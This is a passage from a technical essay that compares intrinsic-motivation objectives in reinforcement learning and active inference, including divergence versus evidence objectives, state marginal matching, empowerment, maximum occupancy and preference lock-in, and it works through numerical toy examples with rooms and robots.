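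Millidge and colleagues illustrate this with a target made of two bell curves, centred on 1 and 4 with variances of 1 and 0.4. They fitted a second pair of bell curves under each objective, adjusting their positions and widths. The evidence objective produced an extremely sharp spike at the target's highest point, while the divergence objective reproduced the target almost exactly. The two objectives agree when the target is a sharp peak.

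They also offer the divergence objective as an explanation of probability matching, which psychologists have often treated as irrational. When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people often choose the worse option about 10% of the time, although they would earn more by never choosing it. A divergence objective predicts this if the target is a distribution over the options themselves, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the target is instead a distribution over payoffs, the prediction depends on how strongly the person wants a payoff, which the target expresses as a probability. Someone who chooses the better option 90% of the time receives a payoff in 82% of trials, so the objective predicts matching only if that probability is exactly 0.82. If it is 0.9 or more, the objective predicts choosing the better option every time.

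In this account, exploration comes from the entropy term. Entropy splits into information gain and noise, H(Q(o)) = I(o; s) + E[H(p(o|s))], so an agent can reduce the divergence by seeking observations that are informative about hidden states. Millidge and colleagues conclude that information-seeking comes from divergence objectives and not from evidence objectives. But noise also raises the entropy, so with a flat target, a meaningless flickering screen would reduce the divergence as much as an equally varied set of informative readings.

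### Expected free energy and the divergence

Expected free energy removes the incentive to seek noise. Its second form, given earlier, is

G = KL( Q(o) || P(o) ) + E[H(p(o|s))]

Adding the ambiguity term cancels the part of the entropy due to noise and leaves only information gain. G ranks plans as the divergence does if every plan has the same ambiguity, and as the evidence objective does if every plan has the same information gain.

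For discrete observations, ambiguity is never negative, so with exact inference G is always at least as large as the divergence. Millidge and colleagues reach an equivalent equation, in which the divergence equals G plus information gain minus the entropy of observations, but they state that G is an upper bound only when the information gain exceeds that entropy. This condition seems to be reversed. G is an upper bound on the divergence when the information gain is no greater than the entropy, which is always true for discrete observations because an observation cannot carry more information than its own entropy.

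Continuous observations are an exception because their entropy can be negative. For a position sensor with a Gaussian error of 10 cm, the ambiguity is −0.88 nats if position is measured in metres and 3.72 nats if in centimetres. Whether G bounds the divergence therefore depends on the units. This does not affect the agent's choices if the sensor is equally accurate everywhere, since every plan then has the same ambiguity.

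Ambiguity can strongly influence behavior when it varies from place to place. In the food grid of Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, the reading for each of the two sources was random, with two equally likely values, unless the agent stood on that source. Ambiguity was therefore 1.39 nats on an ordinary square and 0.69 on a food source. The shortest route between the sources crossed seven ordinary squares, which added about 4.9 nats before discounting, compared with staying on a source. Because the agent's preferences were nearly flat, this penalty probably explains much of its tendency to stay near one source.

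### When a preference becomes a reward

Suppose now that the agent knows the current state and the rules of its world, that every action has a certain result, and that the agent compares fixed sequences of actions. Each plan then leads to one known series of outcomes. Ambiguity and information gain are both zero, and expected free energy reduces to

G = −Σ log P(o_t)

Minimising G is now the same as maximising a reward of log P(o) at every step. This applies to both versions of Pepper if its five networks agree, because the term for information about the model's parameters is then also zero. Pepper's learned preference is then a learned reward, and the reward for each category is the logarithm of that category's share of the counts.

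The self-prior agent's objective can match SMiRL's under the same conditions. Its information term disappears, and so does its term for varied actions, since a fixed plan contains no randomness. The remaining term, log P_self(v), equals SMiRL's reward, log p_θ(s), if each observation identifies the state, both agents fit the same density to the same data, and both hold that density fixed while they plan. SMiRL normally does not hold it fixed.

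Converting a reward into a preference distribution by exponentiating and normalising it subtracts a constant from the reward at every step. This doesn't change which plan is best if all plans have the same length, but it can if the agent is able to end the episode early. For example, if three rooms each give a reward of 1 per step, the conversion gives each a log preference of −1.10, so the agent now does better the sooner it stops.

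The comparison also depends on how the agent picks a plan. An active inference agent usually picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(−G), which here is the product of the preferences along the plan. If three one-step plans lead to the kitchen, hall and bedroom, and the preferences for those rooms are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the agent goes to the kitchen 70% of the time. Its choices match the target even though each plan's score is an evidence objective. This match quickly disappears as plans get longer. If the three plans are to spend ten steps in one of the rooms, the agent chooses the kitchen more than 99.99% of the time.

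### Matching at every step or over the whole episode

State marginal matching minimises a KL divergence to a target, as does minimising the risk term in expected free energy when the preference covers states. However, active inference sums a separate divergence for each future step, whereas Lee and colleagues pool all the steps of an episode into one distribution before comparing it with the target.

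Write ρ_t for the distribution over states at step t, and ρ for its average over the T steps of an episode, which is the state marginal. Adding and subtracting log ρ(s) inside the sum gives

(1/T) Σ KL(ρ_t || p*) = (1/T) Σ KL(ρ_t || ρ) + KL(ρ || p*)

The first term on the right is the mutual information between the state and the time step, so

(1/T) Σ KL(ρ_t || p*) = KL(ρ || p*) + I(s; t)

The agent that matches at every step therefore incurs an extra penalty for being in different places at predictable times. The table applies this to ten-step episodes in which the robot can start in any room and its target is 40% kitchen, 10% hall and 50% bedroom.

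| Behaviour | KL(ρ \|\| p*) | I(s; t) | Average divergence per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in the bedroom | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Four steps in the kitchen, one in the hall, five in the bedroom | 0 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Picks a room in the target proportions and stays there | 0 | 0 | 0 |

State marginal matching gives the patrol a perfect score. An agent that sums the risk at each step prefers to stay in the bedroom, because it can predict exactly which room it will be in at each step of the patrol. A designer could make the patrol attractive to this agent by specifying a separate preference for each time step.

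The two objectives are equal only if the distribution over states stays the same throughout the episode, as in the last row. They can come close in long episodes, because under many policies the distribution gradually stops depending on the starting state and becomes stable. The distribution never settles for a robot on a fixed schedule. If its plan is certain, the time step determines the state, so I(s; t) equals H(ρ). The average divergence is then KL(ρ || p*) + H(ρ), which equals −E[log p*(s)]. This is the evidence objective again, which is why a preference becomes an ordinary reward under a fixed plan.

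### One divergence, many intrinsic rewards

Hafner, Ortega and colleagues (2020), in *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization*, derive a wider range of objectives from a single KL divergence. They divide everything in the system into inputs, x, which the agent receives through its sensors, and latent variables, z, such as its actions, skills or beliefs. The agent tries to bring the actual joint distribution, p(x, z), close to a target, τ(x, z). The divergence splits into two parts:

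KL( p(x, z) || τ(x, z) ) = E[KL( p(x|z) || τ(x) )] − E[log τ(z|x) − log p(z)]

The first part compares the inputs that follow from each value of z with the inputs that have high probability under the target. The second part is the lower bound on mutual information that DIAYN uses, with τ(z|x) as the network that predicts z from the inputs. The choice of latent variable and target determines which intrinsic reward results.

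| Latent variable | Target | Resulting term | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Preferences over inputs | Entropy of inputs | Skew-Fit, RND |
| Actions | Does not link actions to inputs | Entropy of actions | SAC |
| Actions | Predicts actions from inputs | Empowerment | Mohamed and Rezende's method |
| Skills | Predicts skills from inputs | Skill discovery | Variational Intrinsic Control, DIAYN |
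| Hidden states | World model | Information gain about states | Active inference |
| Model parameters | World model | Information gain about parameters | VIME, Plan2Explore |

Empowerment here means realised rather than potential empowerment. In the SAC row, the target must also include the environment's transition probabilities. These cancel the entropy of inputs, so the agent explores only by varying its actions.

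The agent never observes hidden states and parameters directly, so the same divergence also trains it to infer them from past inputs. It does know which actions and skills it has used, so these affect only the terms for the future. Hafner and colleagues argue that any agent that learns a representation should therefore also seek information about it. Their paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

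The table shows that each intrinsic reward appears in the joint divergence, but it does not show that minimising the whole divergence maximises that reward. Millidge and colleagues split the same quantity differently:

KL( p(x, z) || τ(x, z) ) = KL( p(x) || τ(x) ) + E[KL( p(z|x) || τ(z|x) )]

If the guessing network becomes exact, the last term is zero and only the divergence objective for inputs remains. The mutual information cancels out because the first part of Hafner and colleagues' equation contains the same amount with the opposite sign.

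Suppose a television has eight channels and the target is uniform over them. One agent has a working remote and picks each channel equally often. Another has a broken remote, and its channels change at random. Both see each channel an eighth of the time, so the joint divergence is zero for both, but empowerment is 2.08 nats with the working remote and zero with the broken one. To recover a preference for the working remote, the noise that remains after each action would have to be the same in both cases, or a designer would have to drop the first part of the equation. Hafner and colleagues present the combination of empowerment with input entropy as an advantage of their approach, but it is a different objective from empowerment alone.

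Hafner and colleagues also compare their divergence with expected free energy and find that theirs subtracts an additional term, the entropy of inputs. They conclude that an active inference agent with nothing left to learn would settle on the most probable input under its model, while an agent minimising their divergence would keep sampling the whole distribution. This difference disappears if the input entropy is the same for every policy. They point out that matching the target then becomes surprise minimisation, as in SMiRL.

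### Curiosity as approximate state marginal matching

Lee and colleagues claim that prediction-error curiosity approximately matches a uniform distribution over states. With a uniform target, their own objective is

max over policies, min over q: E[−log q(s)]

If the density model q is a variational autoencoder, −log q(s) is roughly the squared error in reconstructing the state, plus a regularising term. The RND bonus has almost the same form, but it uses the error in predicting a random network's output. Other curiosity methods use the error in predicting the next state. In each case, the policy is rewarded for large errors while the model is trained to reduce them.

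The approximation is good early in training, when states the agent has rarely visited are also states it predicts badly. It breaks down once the model has learned. Prediction error can then be zero in every state, but surprise cannot, because the states' probabilities must sum to 1. If an agent visits ten states equally often, its best density model still gives each of them a surprise of 2.30 nats. These equal rewards don't favour any state while the visits stay even. But if the agent begins to neglect a state, a density model that is updated as its behaviour changes will make that state more rewarding, whereas a curious agent gets no reward for returning to a state it already predicts perfectly.

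Random outcomes cause a different failure. A model that predicts the next state keeps making errors on a noisy television, so the agent keeps visiting the television more often than a uniform target specifies.

Any reward that falls as visits rise can lead to even coverage when the target is uniform, if even coverage is possible and the agent averages over its past policies. When the target is uneven, only the logarithm gives the right proportions. Suppose a designer wants a robot to spend 80% of its time in one room and 20% in another, and adds log p*(s) to a bonus of 1/ρ(s) instead of −log ρ(s). The two rooms then give equal rewards when the robot spends 66% of its time in the first.

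Curiosity methods also usually lack the historical averaging that state marginal matching relies on. Lee and colleagues suggest that they still work because the agent keeps its old experiences in memory, and these approximate the average over all past policies even if the current policy visits few states.

### Shared machinery and constrained entropy

While the identities relate particular objectives to one another, the framework of Biehl and colleagues gives the agents a common structure in which other motivations can replace expected free energy. For each possible sequence of actions, the agent computes a joint distribution over future sensor readings, hidden states and model parameters. An intrinsic motivation is a function that takes these distributions and an action sequence and returns a number. Examples include expected free energy, empowerment and predictive information, which is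 the mutual information between the next few sensor readings and the few after those. The objective of "knowledge-seeking" agents is identical to the parameter information gain in active inference.

Biehl and colleagues mostly leave out the divergence from preferred outcomes because they consider it extrinsic, but note that a designer could add it to any of these motivations. They also could not find a model in which ordinary variational inference produces the active inference agent exactly. To get close, they had to build the rule for choosing plans into the model. The shared mathematical framework is useful for fair comparisons, but it does not make the motivations similar, since even a function that counted the red pixels an agent expected to see would use the same distributions.

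Kiefer makes the stronger claim that active inference, empowerment and maximum occupancy are all forms of constrained entropy maximisation. In each, the agent keeps its options varied, subject to a constraint such as controllability or staying close to its preferences. This description seems right because entropy appears in all three objectives. Kiefer's derivation of a closer link between empowerment and active inference is less convincing. Kiefer writes the mutual information between plans and outcomes as the entropy of plans minus the entropy of outcomes given the plan. The correct expression has the entropy of outcomes as its first term, so the two agree only if plans and outcomes have equal entropy. For a robot with 100 equally likely plans that all end in the same room, Kiefer's formula gives 4.61 nats, but the true mutual information is zero.

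The two objectives can even rank situations in opposite orders. Suppose the robot has no preference between two rooms and can always see which one it is in. A motor that takes it to one of them at random provides 0.69 nats of information gain on arrival, whereas a reliable motor provides none because the robot already knows where it will be. Empowerment is higher with the reliable motor, as in the earlier example of the faulty motor.

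### Maximum occupancy and its rivals

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the maximum occupancy principle as an alternative to both active inference and empowerment. Their agent maximises the variety of its future paths:

V(s) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( α H(A|s_t) + β H(S′|s_t, a_t) ) ]

Here γ discounts later steps, α weights the entropy of actions, and β weights the entropy of the states that follow. The paper proves that this kind of path entropy is the only measure that meets a few conditions: rare paths count for more than common ones, the measure changes smoothly with probability, and the occupancy of a path is the sum of the occupancies of its parts.

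In one experiment, agents moved through four rooms, each with a food source, and lost energy as in the food grid. The occupancy agent visited all four rooms, and when its energy was low it went to food with almost no variation in its route. An agent that moved at random soon died. An agent rewarded for food spent most of its time near one source, even though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues added enough randomness to its actions to reduce its survival time to that of the occupancy agent.

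These experiments show that an entropy objective can produce behaviour that looks goal-directed. They don't show how it compares with other intrinsic objectives, because neither of the agents used for comparison had one. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also report that empowerment and free-energy agents tend to collapse into deterministic behaviour. Kiefer replies that a fuller version of active inference also maximises the entropy of the agent's plans. Minimising the expected G minus this entropy gives the usual rule of choosing plans with probability proportional to exp(−G), so how deterministic the agent is depends partly on how strongly that rule favours plans with low G.

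Kiefer also objects that the agents in these experiments could see the whole state, so the ambiguity term had no effect, and that β was zero by default. The first objection does not apply to Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's food grid, where agents could not see the food from a distance. But they kept β at zero, so their occupancy agent maximised only the entropy of its actions.

With β at zero and α at 1, maximum occupancy is closely related to the SAC row in the table. The entropy of actions splits into a KL divergence and the logarithm of the number of available actions:

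H(A|s) = −KL( π(·|s) || uniform ) + log |A(s)|

The first term alone would make the agent act at random everywhere, including where that would kill it, so its survival depends on the second term. In the food grid, an agent with energy had five actions and an agent without energy had one, so the agent effectively received a reward of log 5, or 1.61 nats, for every step it stayed alive. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues recognise that this difference comes from the number of available actions. They define an extrinsic reward as one that depends on neither the policy nor the transition probabilities. log |A(s)| appears to fit that definition, although it comes from the agent's range of actions and not from a task.

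This supports Kiefer's argument that the principle contains a hidden constraint. The agent avoids death because, in the model, a dead agent has only one action and zero entropy. Kiefer points out that physical death is closer to the opposite, since a body gains entropy as it decays into its surroundings. The agent values staying alive only because the researcher decided which entropy counts as the agent's own.

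### A target that fits any behaviour

A more general objection to explaining behaviour as minimising a KL divergence is that a target can be chosen to fit any stable behaviour. Suppose a robot spends all day facing a wall. If its target assigns a probability of 1 to facing the wall, the divergence is zero and the robot's behaviour counts as optimal. Hafner and colleagues acknowledge that without limits on the target, their framework "can describe any system".

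Ordinary reward maximisation has the same weakness, since every policy is optimal if the reward is always zero. Either explanation is informative only if something other than the observed behaviour fixes the target or the reward. State marginal matching meets this condition when a designer specifies the proportions before training. The condition is harder to meet with a learned preference, because the agent learns its target from data that its own behaviour produces.

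Hafner and colleagues propose narrowing their framework by hypothesizing that intelligent agents use expressive world models as their targets. They suggest testing this on artificial agents and by modelling natural behaviour. The hypothesis excludes some simple targets, but "expressive" would need a precise definition before an experiment could count against it.

The objection does not affect the identities, which hold for any target. They also show how to test one objective against another once the target is known. Millidge and colleagues call for experiments on whether people and other agents seek the target's peak or match the whole distribution. Probability matching alone would not settle this, because an evidence-seeking agent that picks plans in proportion to exp(−G) also matches its target on one-step choices. Changing the number of plans that lead to each outcome would help to distinguish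 this agent from one that minimises the divergence. If the target gives the kitchen and the bedroom equal probability, but two one-step plans lead to the kitchen and only one to the bedroom, the evidence-seeking agent will go to the kitchen two-thirds of the time, while the divergence-minimising agent will still go there half the time.

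## Where the objectives differ in substance

We can test whether two objectives differ in substance by giving two agents, one with each objective, the same experience and options and seeing whether they choose differently. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change any of an agent's choices, and neither does adding a constant when all plans have the same length, so these are only changes of notation.

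### One density model, two directions

Suppose the robot vacuum cleaner has spent half its time in the kitchen and a quarter in each of the other rooms, and its density model, p, has learned these shares. With SMiRL's reward, log p(s), the robot earns −0.69 in the kitchen and −1.39 in either of the other rooms. If it maximises state entropy instead, its reward is −log p(s), so it earns 0.69 in the kitchen and 1.39 in either of the other rooms. The SMiRL robot therefore returns to the kitchen, while the entropy-maximising robot goes to the hall or the bedroom.

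Each choice also affects the next one. If the robot has divided its time equally, all three rooms are equally rewarding under either objective. One extra visit to the kitchen then makes the kitchen more attractive to the familiarity-seeker, which moves further from an equal split, and less attractive to the entropy-maximiser, which moves back towards one.

The sign also affects how many stable policies are possible. In *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni look for a policy that is the best response to the reward −log d, where d is the distribution of that policy's own visits. In deterministic worlds, exactly one such policy exists, provided that the objective also penalises departures from a default policy. With the sign reversed and no such penalty, there is at least one for every room the robot can stay in, because a robot that never leaves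 a room has a density of 1 there, which makes staying its best choice.

Defining a new preference, P′(s), proportional to 1/p(s) moves the difference in sign from the reward to the learning rule but does not remove it. In the example, P′ is 0.2 for the kitchen and 0.4 for each of the other rooms, so an agent that seeks likely states under P′ behaves like an entropy-maximiser. Each visit to a room must then lower the preference for it, whereas Pepper's update raises it.

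The same reversal separates DIAYN, which learns distinguishable skills, from GAIL, which imitates an expert. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) compare the two in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*. Both methods use the average KL divergence from each policy's state marginal to the average marginal across policies. DIAYN maximises this divergence to make its skills more distinct, while GAIL treats the agent and the expert as two skills and minimises it so that an observer cannot tell them apart.

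### A target that moves with the agent

State marginal matching uses a target fixed before training, whereas Pepper and the self-prior agent estimate theirs from experience, which their own behaviour helps produce.

Suppose two robots have each spent 100 steps in a flat: 40 in the kitchen, 10 in the hall and 50 in the bedroom. One robot has those proportions as a fixed target, while the other has learned them as a preference. Someone then shuts both in the kitchen for 900 steps.

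| Room | Share of all 1,000 steps | Reward with the fixed target, log p* − log ρ | Reward with the learned preference, log P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | 0.94 | −0.85 | −0.06 |
| Hall | 0.01 | 2.30 | −4.61 |
| Bedroom | 0.05 | 2.30 | −3.00 |

When the door opens, the robot with the fixed target leaves the kitchen to make up for the time it missed elsewhere, while the robot with the learned preference stays.

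The two rewards also differ in form, because the fixed-target robot tries to match a distribution and the other seeks its peak. But the robots would still differ if both had a matching objective. Only a change in behaviour can reduce the divergence from a fixed target, whereas a learned target can itself change to fit the behaviour. Once it has done so, the divergence is KL(ρ || ρ), which is zero for every ρ, so the robot has no reason to leave the kitchen or to stay.

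### Early luck and lock-in

If a learned target can settle anywhere, chance may decide where it does. The Pólya urn, a standard model in probability theory, illustrates this. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. The balls correspond to the preference counts of a robot that chooses between two rooms. Each count starts at 1. The robot chooses a room with probability proportional to its count, and each visit adds 1 to that room's count.

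After two choices, the probability of two visits to the left room is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The probability of two visits to the right room is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one visit to each. In general, after n choices, every number of left visits from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). The left room's long-run share of visits is therefore equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1.

Early choices largely determine the long-run share of visits to the left. If eight of the first ten visits are to the left, that share will average 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.12. After 1,000 visits, one more visit changes the preference by less than 0.001.

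The results depend heavily on how strongly the robot favours the larger count. The table compares five rules, each starting from counts of 1 and 1.

| How the robot chooses | Chance of left after one visit to the left | Left's long-run share |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the counts | 0.67 | Any value from 0 to 1 |
| Samples a preference and takes the likelier room | 0.75 | 0 or 1 |
| In proportion to exp(−G), with plans to stay ten steps in one room | 0.999 | 0 or 1 |
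| Always the more visited room | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Always the less visited room | 0 | 0.5 |

The robot that always chooses the more visited room keeps returning to whichever room it visits first. The robot that samples a preference, as Pepper sometimes does, has a 58% chance of repeating its first choice forever. Only the last rule, which uses the same sign as the entropy maximiser, gives the same result every time.

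Forgetting does not necessarily prevent lock-in. Suppose the robot chooses in proportion to its last ten visits only. Sooner or later all ten will be to the same room, and it will never leave, because it has forgotten its visits to the other one. If it keeps the two initial counts, it still has a 1 in 12 chance of leaving at each step. A robot that always takes the more visited room stays locked in even with the initial counts.

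Forgetting limits how strong a preference can become. With a memory of ten visits and initial counts of 1, the difference in log preference cannot exceed log 11, or about 2.4 nats, so an information bonus above that would always draw the robot away from its habit. Without forgetting, the difference can grow until it outweighs any fixed bonus. The limit may explain why Pepper's agents kept exploring when they remembered only five episodes.

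The effect of information gain depends on how long it lasts. A constant bonus of 2 nats for the right room overrides the counts until the left room's count is 7.4 times as large as the right room's. But if the robot hasn't visited either room yet, the bonus sends it to the right room first, and counts build up there until it is locked in. Curiosity that fades as the robot learns can reduce lock-in more if the robot chooses rooms in proportion to its counts. If curiosity first produces 50 visits to each room, the standard deviation of the long-run share of visits falls from 0.29 to 0.05. If the robot instead always chooses the more visited room, the next visit still determines which room it settles in.

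To model volatility, suppose that something carries the robot to a random room on 10% of steps. If the robot otherwise chooses rooms in proportion to its counts, it now eventually divides its time equally between them, whatever happened at the start. This correction is extremely slow, because the robot's total experience must grow about 1,000-fold to halve the remaining imbalance. If the robot otherwise takes the more visited room, it ends up spending 95% of its time in one room. Volatility then weakens its preference, but early luck still influences which room it prefers. Pepper also takes the plan with the best score, which is consistent with its return to repetitive behaviour when its map changed at every step, although the urn leaves out most of what Pepper computes.

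An observer cannot always tell from behaviour alone whether a robot is learning a preference. Suppose another robot has a fixed, hidden bias towards the left room, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and never learns. Every sequence of visits has exactly the same probability for this robot as for the one that chooses in proportion to its counts, so an observer can distinguish them only by intervening. If someone shuts each robot in the left room for its first 98 steps, the counting robot will then choose left 99% of the time, and the other robot's bias will be unchanged.

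### How preferences limit what an agent learns

The urn has no world model, but in an agent that has one, a preference can also affect what the agent knows. *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (Grimbly, Kuske et al., 2026) studied this in an active inference agent that needs food, water and oxygen. The agent lived on a 6×6 grid with one food tile and one water tile, and it died if any need reached its limit. Drinking put it underwater, where its oxygen fell. It received noisy signals about its body and had to learn how those signals related to its actual needs.

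Preferences for food and water stayed fixed in one condition and increased with the agent's estimated hunger and thirst in another. These preferences did not appear in the rule for learning about the body, and no agent received a bonus for improving its model. Preferences could therefore affect learning only through the states the agent visited.

The agents with changing preferences visited a smaller share of the levels of need than those with fixed preferences, by 7 to 12 percentage points (95% confidence interval). Grimbly and colleagues measured how well the agents learned by the probability their models assigned to the correct signal. Averaged over all levels, this probability was 0.02 to 0.04 lower for the agents with changing preferences, but it was 0.008 higher on the levels they visited. These agents learned slightly more about familiar conditions, while their models of rarely visited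 ones stayed close to the vague starting point.

These effects are small, and the narrower experience came with benefits. The changing preferences kept the agents' most urgent need further from its lethal limit. They also improved average survival across 72 more layouts, though not on the 24 that the researchers had classed as difficult beforehand.

The preferences in this study followed a hand-written rule, so the experiment tests only part of the feedback in a learned preference. It shows that preferences can narrow an agent's experience and thereby leave gaps in its model. Pepper's experiments excluded this effect by freezing the world model before preference learning began. An agent that learned its model and preferences together could come to prefer a few states while learning too little about the others to predict them well. A bonus for information about the model's parameters would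 work against this unless the preferences outweighed it.

### Why a fixed reward cannot express state entropy

An ordinary reinforcement learning objective is the average reward, Σ r(s) d(s), which is linear in d, where d(s) is the share of time spent in state s. State entropy, −Σ d(s) log d(s), is strictly concave in d, which means the average of two different distributions has higher entropy than the two have on average.

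If an agent splits its time between two rooms and spends a share x in the left one, any fixed reward for each room makes the average reward linear in x. The average is then highest when the agent spends all its time in one room, unless both rooms earn the same, in which case every x is equally good. The entropy of the split is highest only at x = 1/2, and no fixed reward makes that the only optimum.

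Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some concave objectives, including entropy, there are environments in which no fixed reward has exactly the same best policies. In those environments, reward is enough only if it may depend on what the agent has already done. Their solution generalises the method of Hazan and colleagues by setting each round's reward to the gradient of the objective at the average of all past behaviour. The value of the average behaviour approaches the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K after K rounds. State marginal matching has the same structure.

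*Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) also describes the slope of the objective as a reward that depends on the policy, and studies such objectives in problems with too many states to list in a table.

If the preference P is frozen rather than learned, the evidence objective Σ d(s) log P(s) is linear in the state distribution d, so log P(s) is an ordinary reward and at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The objective of matching d to P is not linear in d, because the KL divergence also contains the entropy of d.

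When the agent starts to learn its preference, the reward changes as it does in an entropy-maximiser, but in the opposite direction. If P eventually equals d, the evidence objective becomes Σ d(s) log d(s), which is the negative entropy of d. This function is convex, so its peaks are at the corners of the set of possible distributions. A flat with three rooms has three peaks, one for always staying in each room. We would expect an agent that climbs towards the nearest corner to lock in as the urn does.

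Linear and concave objectives also differ in how they treat a single episode. Suppose a robot picks one of two rooms at random and stays there for the whole episode. If the left room gives a reward of 1 and the right room gives 0, the average reward, which is linear, is 0.5 whether we average over separate episodes or pool all the visits first. The entropy of the robot's room visits, which is concave, is 0.69 nats if we pool the visits first but zero in every separate episode.

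*Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning* (Mutti, De Santi and colleagues, 2022) shows that the best policy can depend on whether state visits are pooled across episodes or counted within a single episode. In an example with three states and six-step episodes, the best policy for pooled visits acted at random in every state, and some of its episodes visited the states unevenly. The best policy for a single episode was deterministic and used the history of visited states to visit each state equally often in every episode.

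Mutti and colleagues also show how to turn the single-episode problem into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem. Each possible history becomes a state, and the agent receives the entropy of its visits as a reward at the end of the episode. This makes the objective linear, but the number of states grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With only three rooms, there are 59,049 possible sequences of ten visits.

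In *Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025), Santos, Sardinha and Melo replace the history with a running record of how often the agent has taken each action in each state. This is more practical, but they prove that finding the best policy is still NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Their approximate method, which needs a simulator of the environment, searches ahead only from the agent's current situation. On FrozenLake it scored 0.40, where lower scores mean more even visits. The best policy for pooled visits scored 0.48 and random actions scored 0.51. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) finds that the distinction can also matter in problems that never end, where Mutti and colleagues had expected it to fade.

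### Whether noise attracts, repels or makes no difference

Randomness that the agent cannot control also affects objectives based on outcomes. In the earlier example, three rooms are quiet and a fourth has a flickering screen whose patterns have an entropy of 3 nats. The table gives the best division of time under four objectives, assuming that each observation identifies the room and that the agent can divide its time freely. Here h(s) is the entropy of the observations in room s.

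| Objective | Best share of time in each room | Time with the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise the entropy of outcomes | Proportional to exp(h) | 87% |
| Maximise the entropy of states | Equal | 25% |
| Minimise expected free energy, flat preference over observations | Equal | 25% |
| Minimise expected free energy, flat preference over states | Proportional to exp(−h) | 1.6% |

When the agent has preferences over observations, outcome entropy rewards noise, as Millidge and colleagues point out, but the ambiguity penalty in expected free energy cancels that reward. When the preferences are over states, the risk term does not reward noise, so the full ambiguity penalty remains and the agent avoids a noisy screen.

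Here, a change of notation does remove part of the difference. Define a new target, P′(s) = P(s) exp(−h(s))/Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Then

KL( Q(s) || P(s) ) + E[h(s)] = KL( Q(s) || P′(s) ) − log Z

Since Z does not depend on the plan, the agent that avoids ambiguity is matching a target that gives noisy states less probability, while the agent that maximises outcome entropy is matching one that gives them more. Provided that each agent knows how noisy every state is, their attitudes to noise amount to different targets, and the agents still behave differently.

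Whether ambiguity has any effect also depends on the observation model. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* computes Pepper's ambiguity from a Gaussian model of the image. If the width of that Gaussian is fixed, every view has the same ambiguity, so ambiguity cannot have contributed to the agents' preference for grey walls.

### Can a richer model absorb the differences?

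A defender of a single framework could reply that these agents differ only in their prior beliefs. A hyperprior is a distribution over possible preferences, like the Dirichlet distribution whose parameters are Pepper's counts. With a suitable hyperprior and a detailed enough model, perhaps one active inference agent could reproduce all the others.

A given target can be treated as the limiting case of a learned one, with initial counts so large that experience hardly changes it. Suppose a robot learns which rooms to prefer by counting the steps it spends in each, and its initial counts are 400,000 for the kitchen, 100,000 for the hall and 500,000 for the bedroom. After 900 steps in the kitchen, its preference for that room rises only from 40% to 40.1%.

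A hyperprior can even reverse the preference, so that the robot seeks the room it has visited less. Suppose the robot's model treats visits like cards dealt from a pack with ten "left" cards and ten "right" cards. After a visit to the left room, nine left cards and ten right cards remain, so right becomes more probable and therefore preferred. After 20 visits, the robot has been to each room exactly ten times. Its preference still comes from Bayes' rule, as Pepper's does. The rooms do not really run out, but the robot behaves this way because an active inference agent acts to make its preferred predictions come true.

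Adding memory to the state can handle concavity in a similar way. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses reward machines, which can base a reward on a limited number of features of the agent's history. In episodes of fixed length, entropy can be written as an ordinary reward if the state includes a large enough record of past visits. SMiRL adds its density parameters to the agent's state for much the same reason.

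These constructions show that the formalism is flexible, but they do not make the agents equivalent. Choosing between an urn that gains a ball after each draw and a pack that loses a card amounts to choosing between +log p and −log p. Adding a record of past visits gives the agent new information and a much harder planning problem. In each case, the richer model reproduces another agent's behaviour because the modeller has built in that agent's distinguishing property.

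The reply is most convincing for the robot with a hidden bias, which matches the urn exactly as long as nobody interferes. But the match fails when someone shuts the robots in a room, unless the model also specifies how confinement affects the bias. Assuming only "some hyperprior" doesn't predict whether a robot will stay or leave when the door opens. A researcher has to specify the hyperprior, and the differences between the objectives reappear in that specification.

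## What each agent ends up pursuing and who can steer it

These objectives are easiest to compare when every agent faces the same choice. Suppose an agent picks one of three places each period. At the wall, it always sees grey. At the screen, it sees one of eight patterns, chosen at random. In the workshop, it presses one of four buttons, each of which lights a different lamp. The agent has spent 24 periods in each place, seeing each pattern three times and lighting each lamp six times. It now knows how everything works, and it can go anywhere in the next period. There are 13 possible outcomes and six actions: go to the wall, go to the screen, or press one of the four buttons.

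### Where each objective leads

An agent that turns its counts into preferences gives grey a probability of 24/72, or 1/3, each lamp 1/12 and each pattern 1/24. If it treats the patterns as observation noise, it has no uncertainty left to resolve. Its expected free energy is then the average of −log P(o):

- at the wall, log 3 = 1.10 nats;
- in the workshop, log 12 = 2.48 nats;
- at the screen, log 24 = 3.18 nats.

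If the agent always takes the action with the lowest value, it goes to the wall, although it has spent no more time there than anywhere else. This is because all 24 visits to the wall added to a single count, while visits to the workshop were spread over four counts and visits to the screen over eight. A surprise-minimising agent that uses the same counts as its density model makes the same choice.

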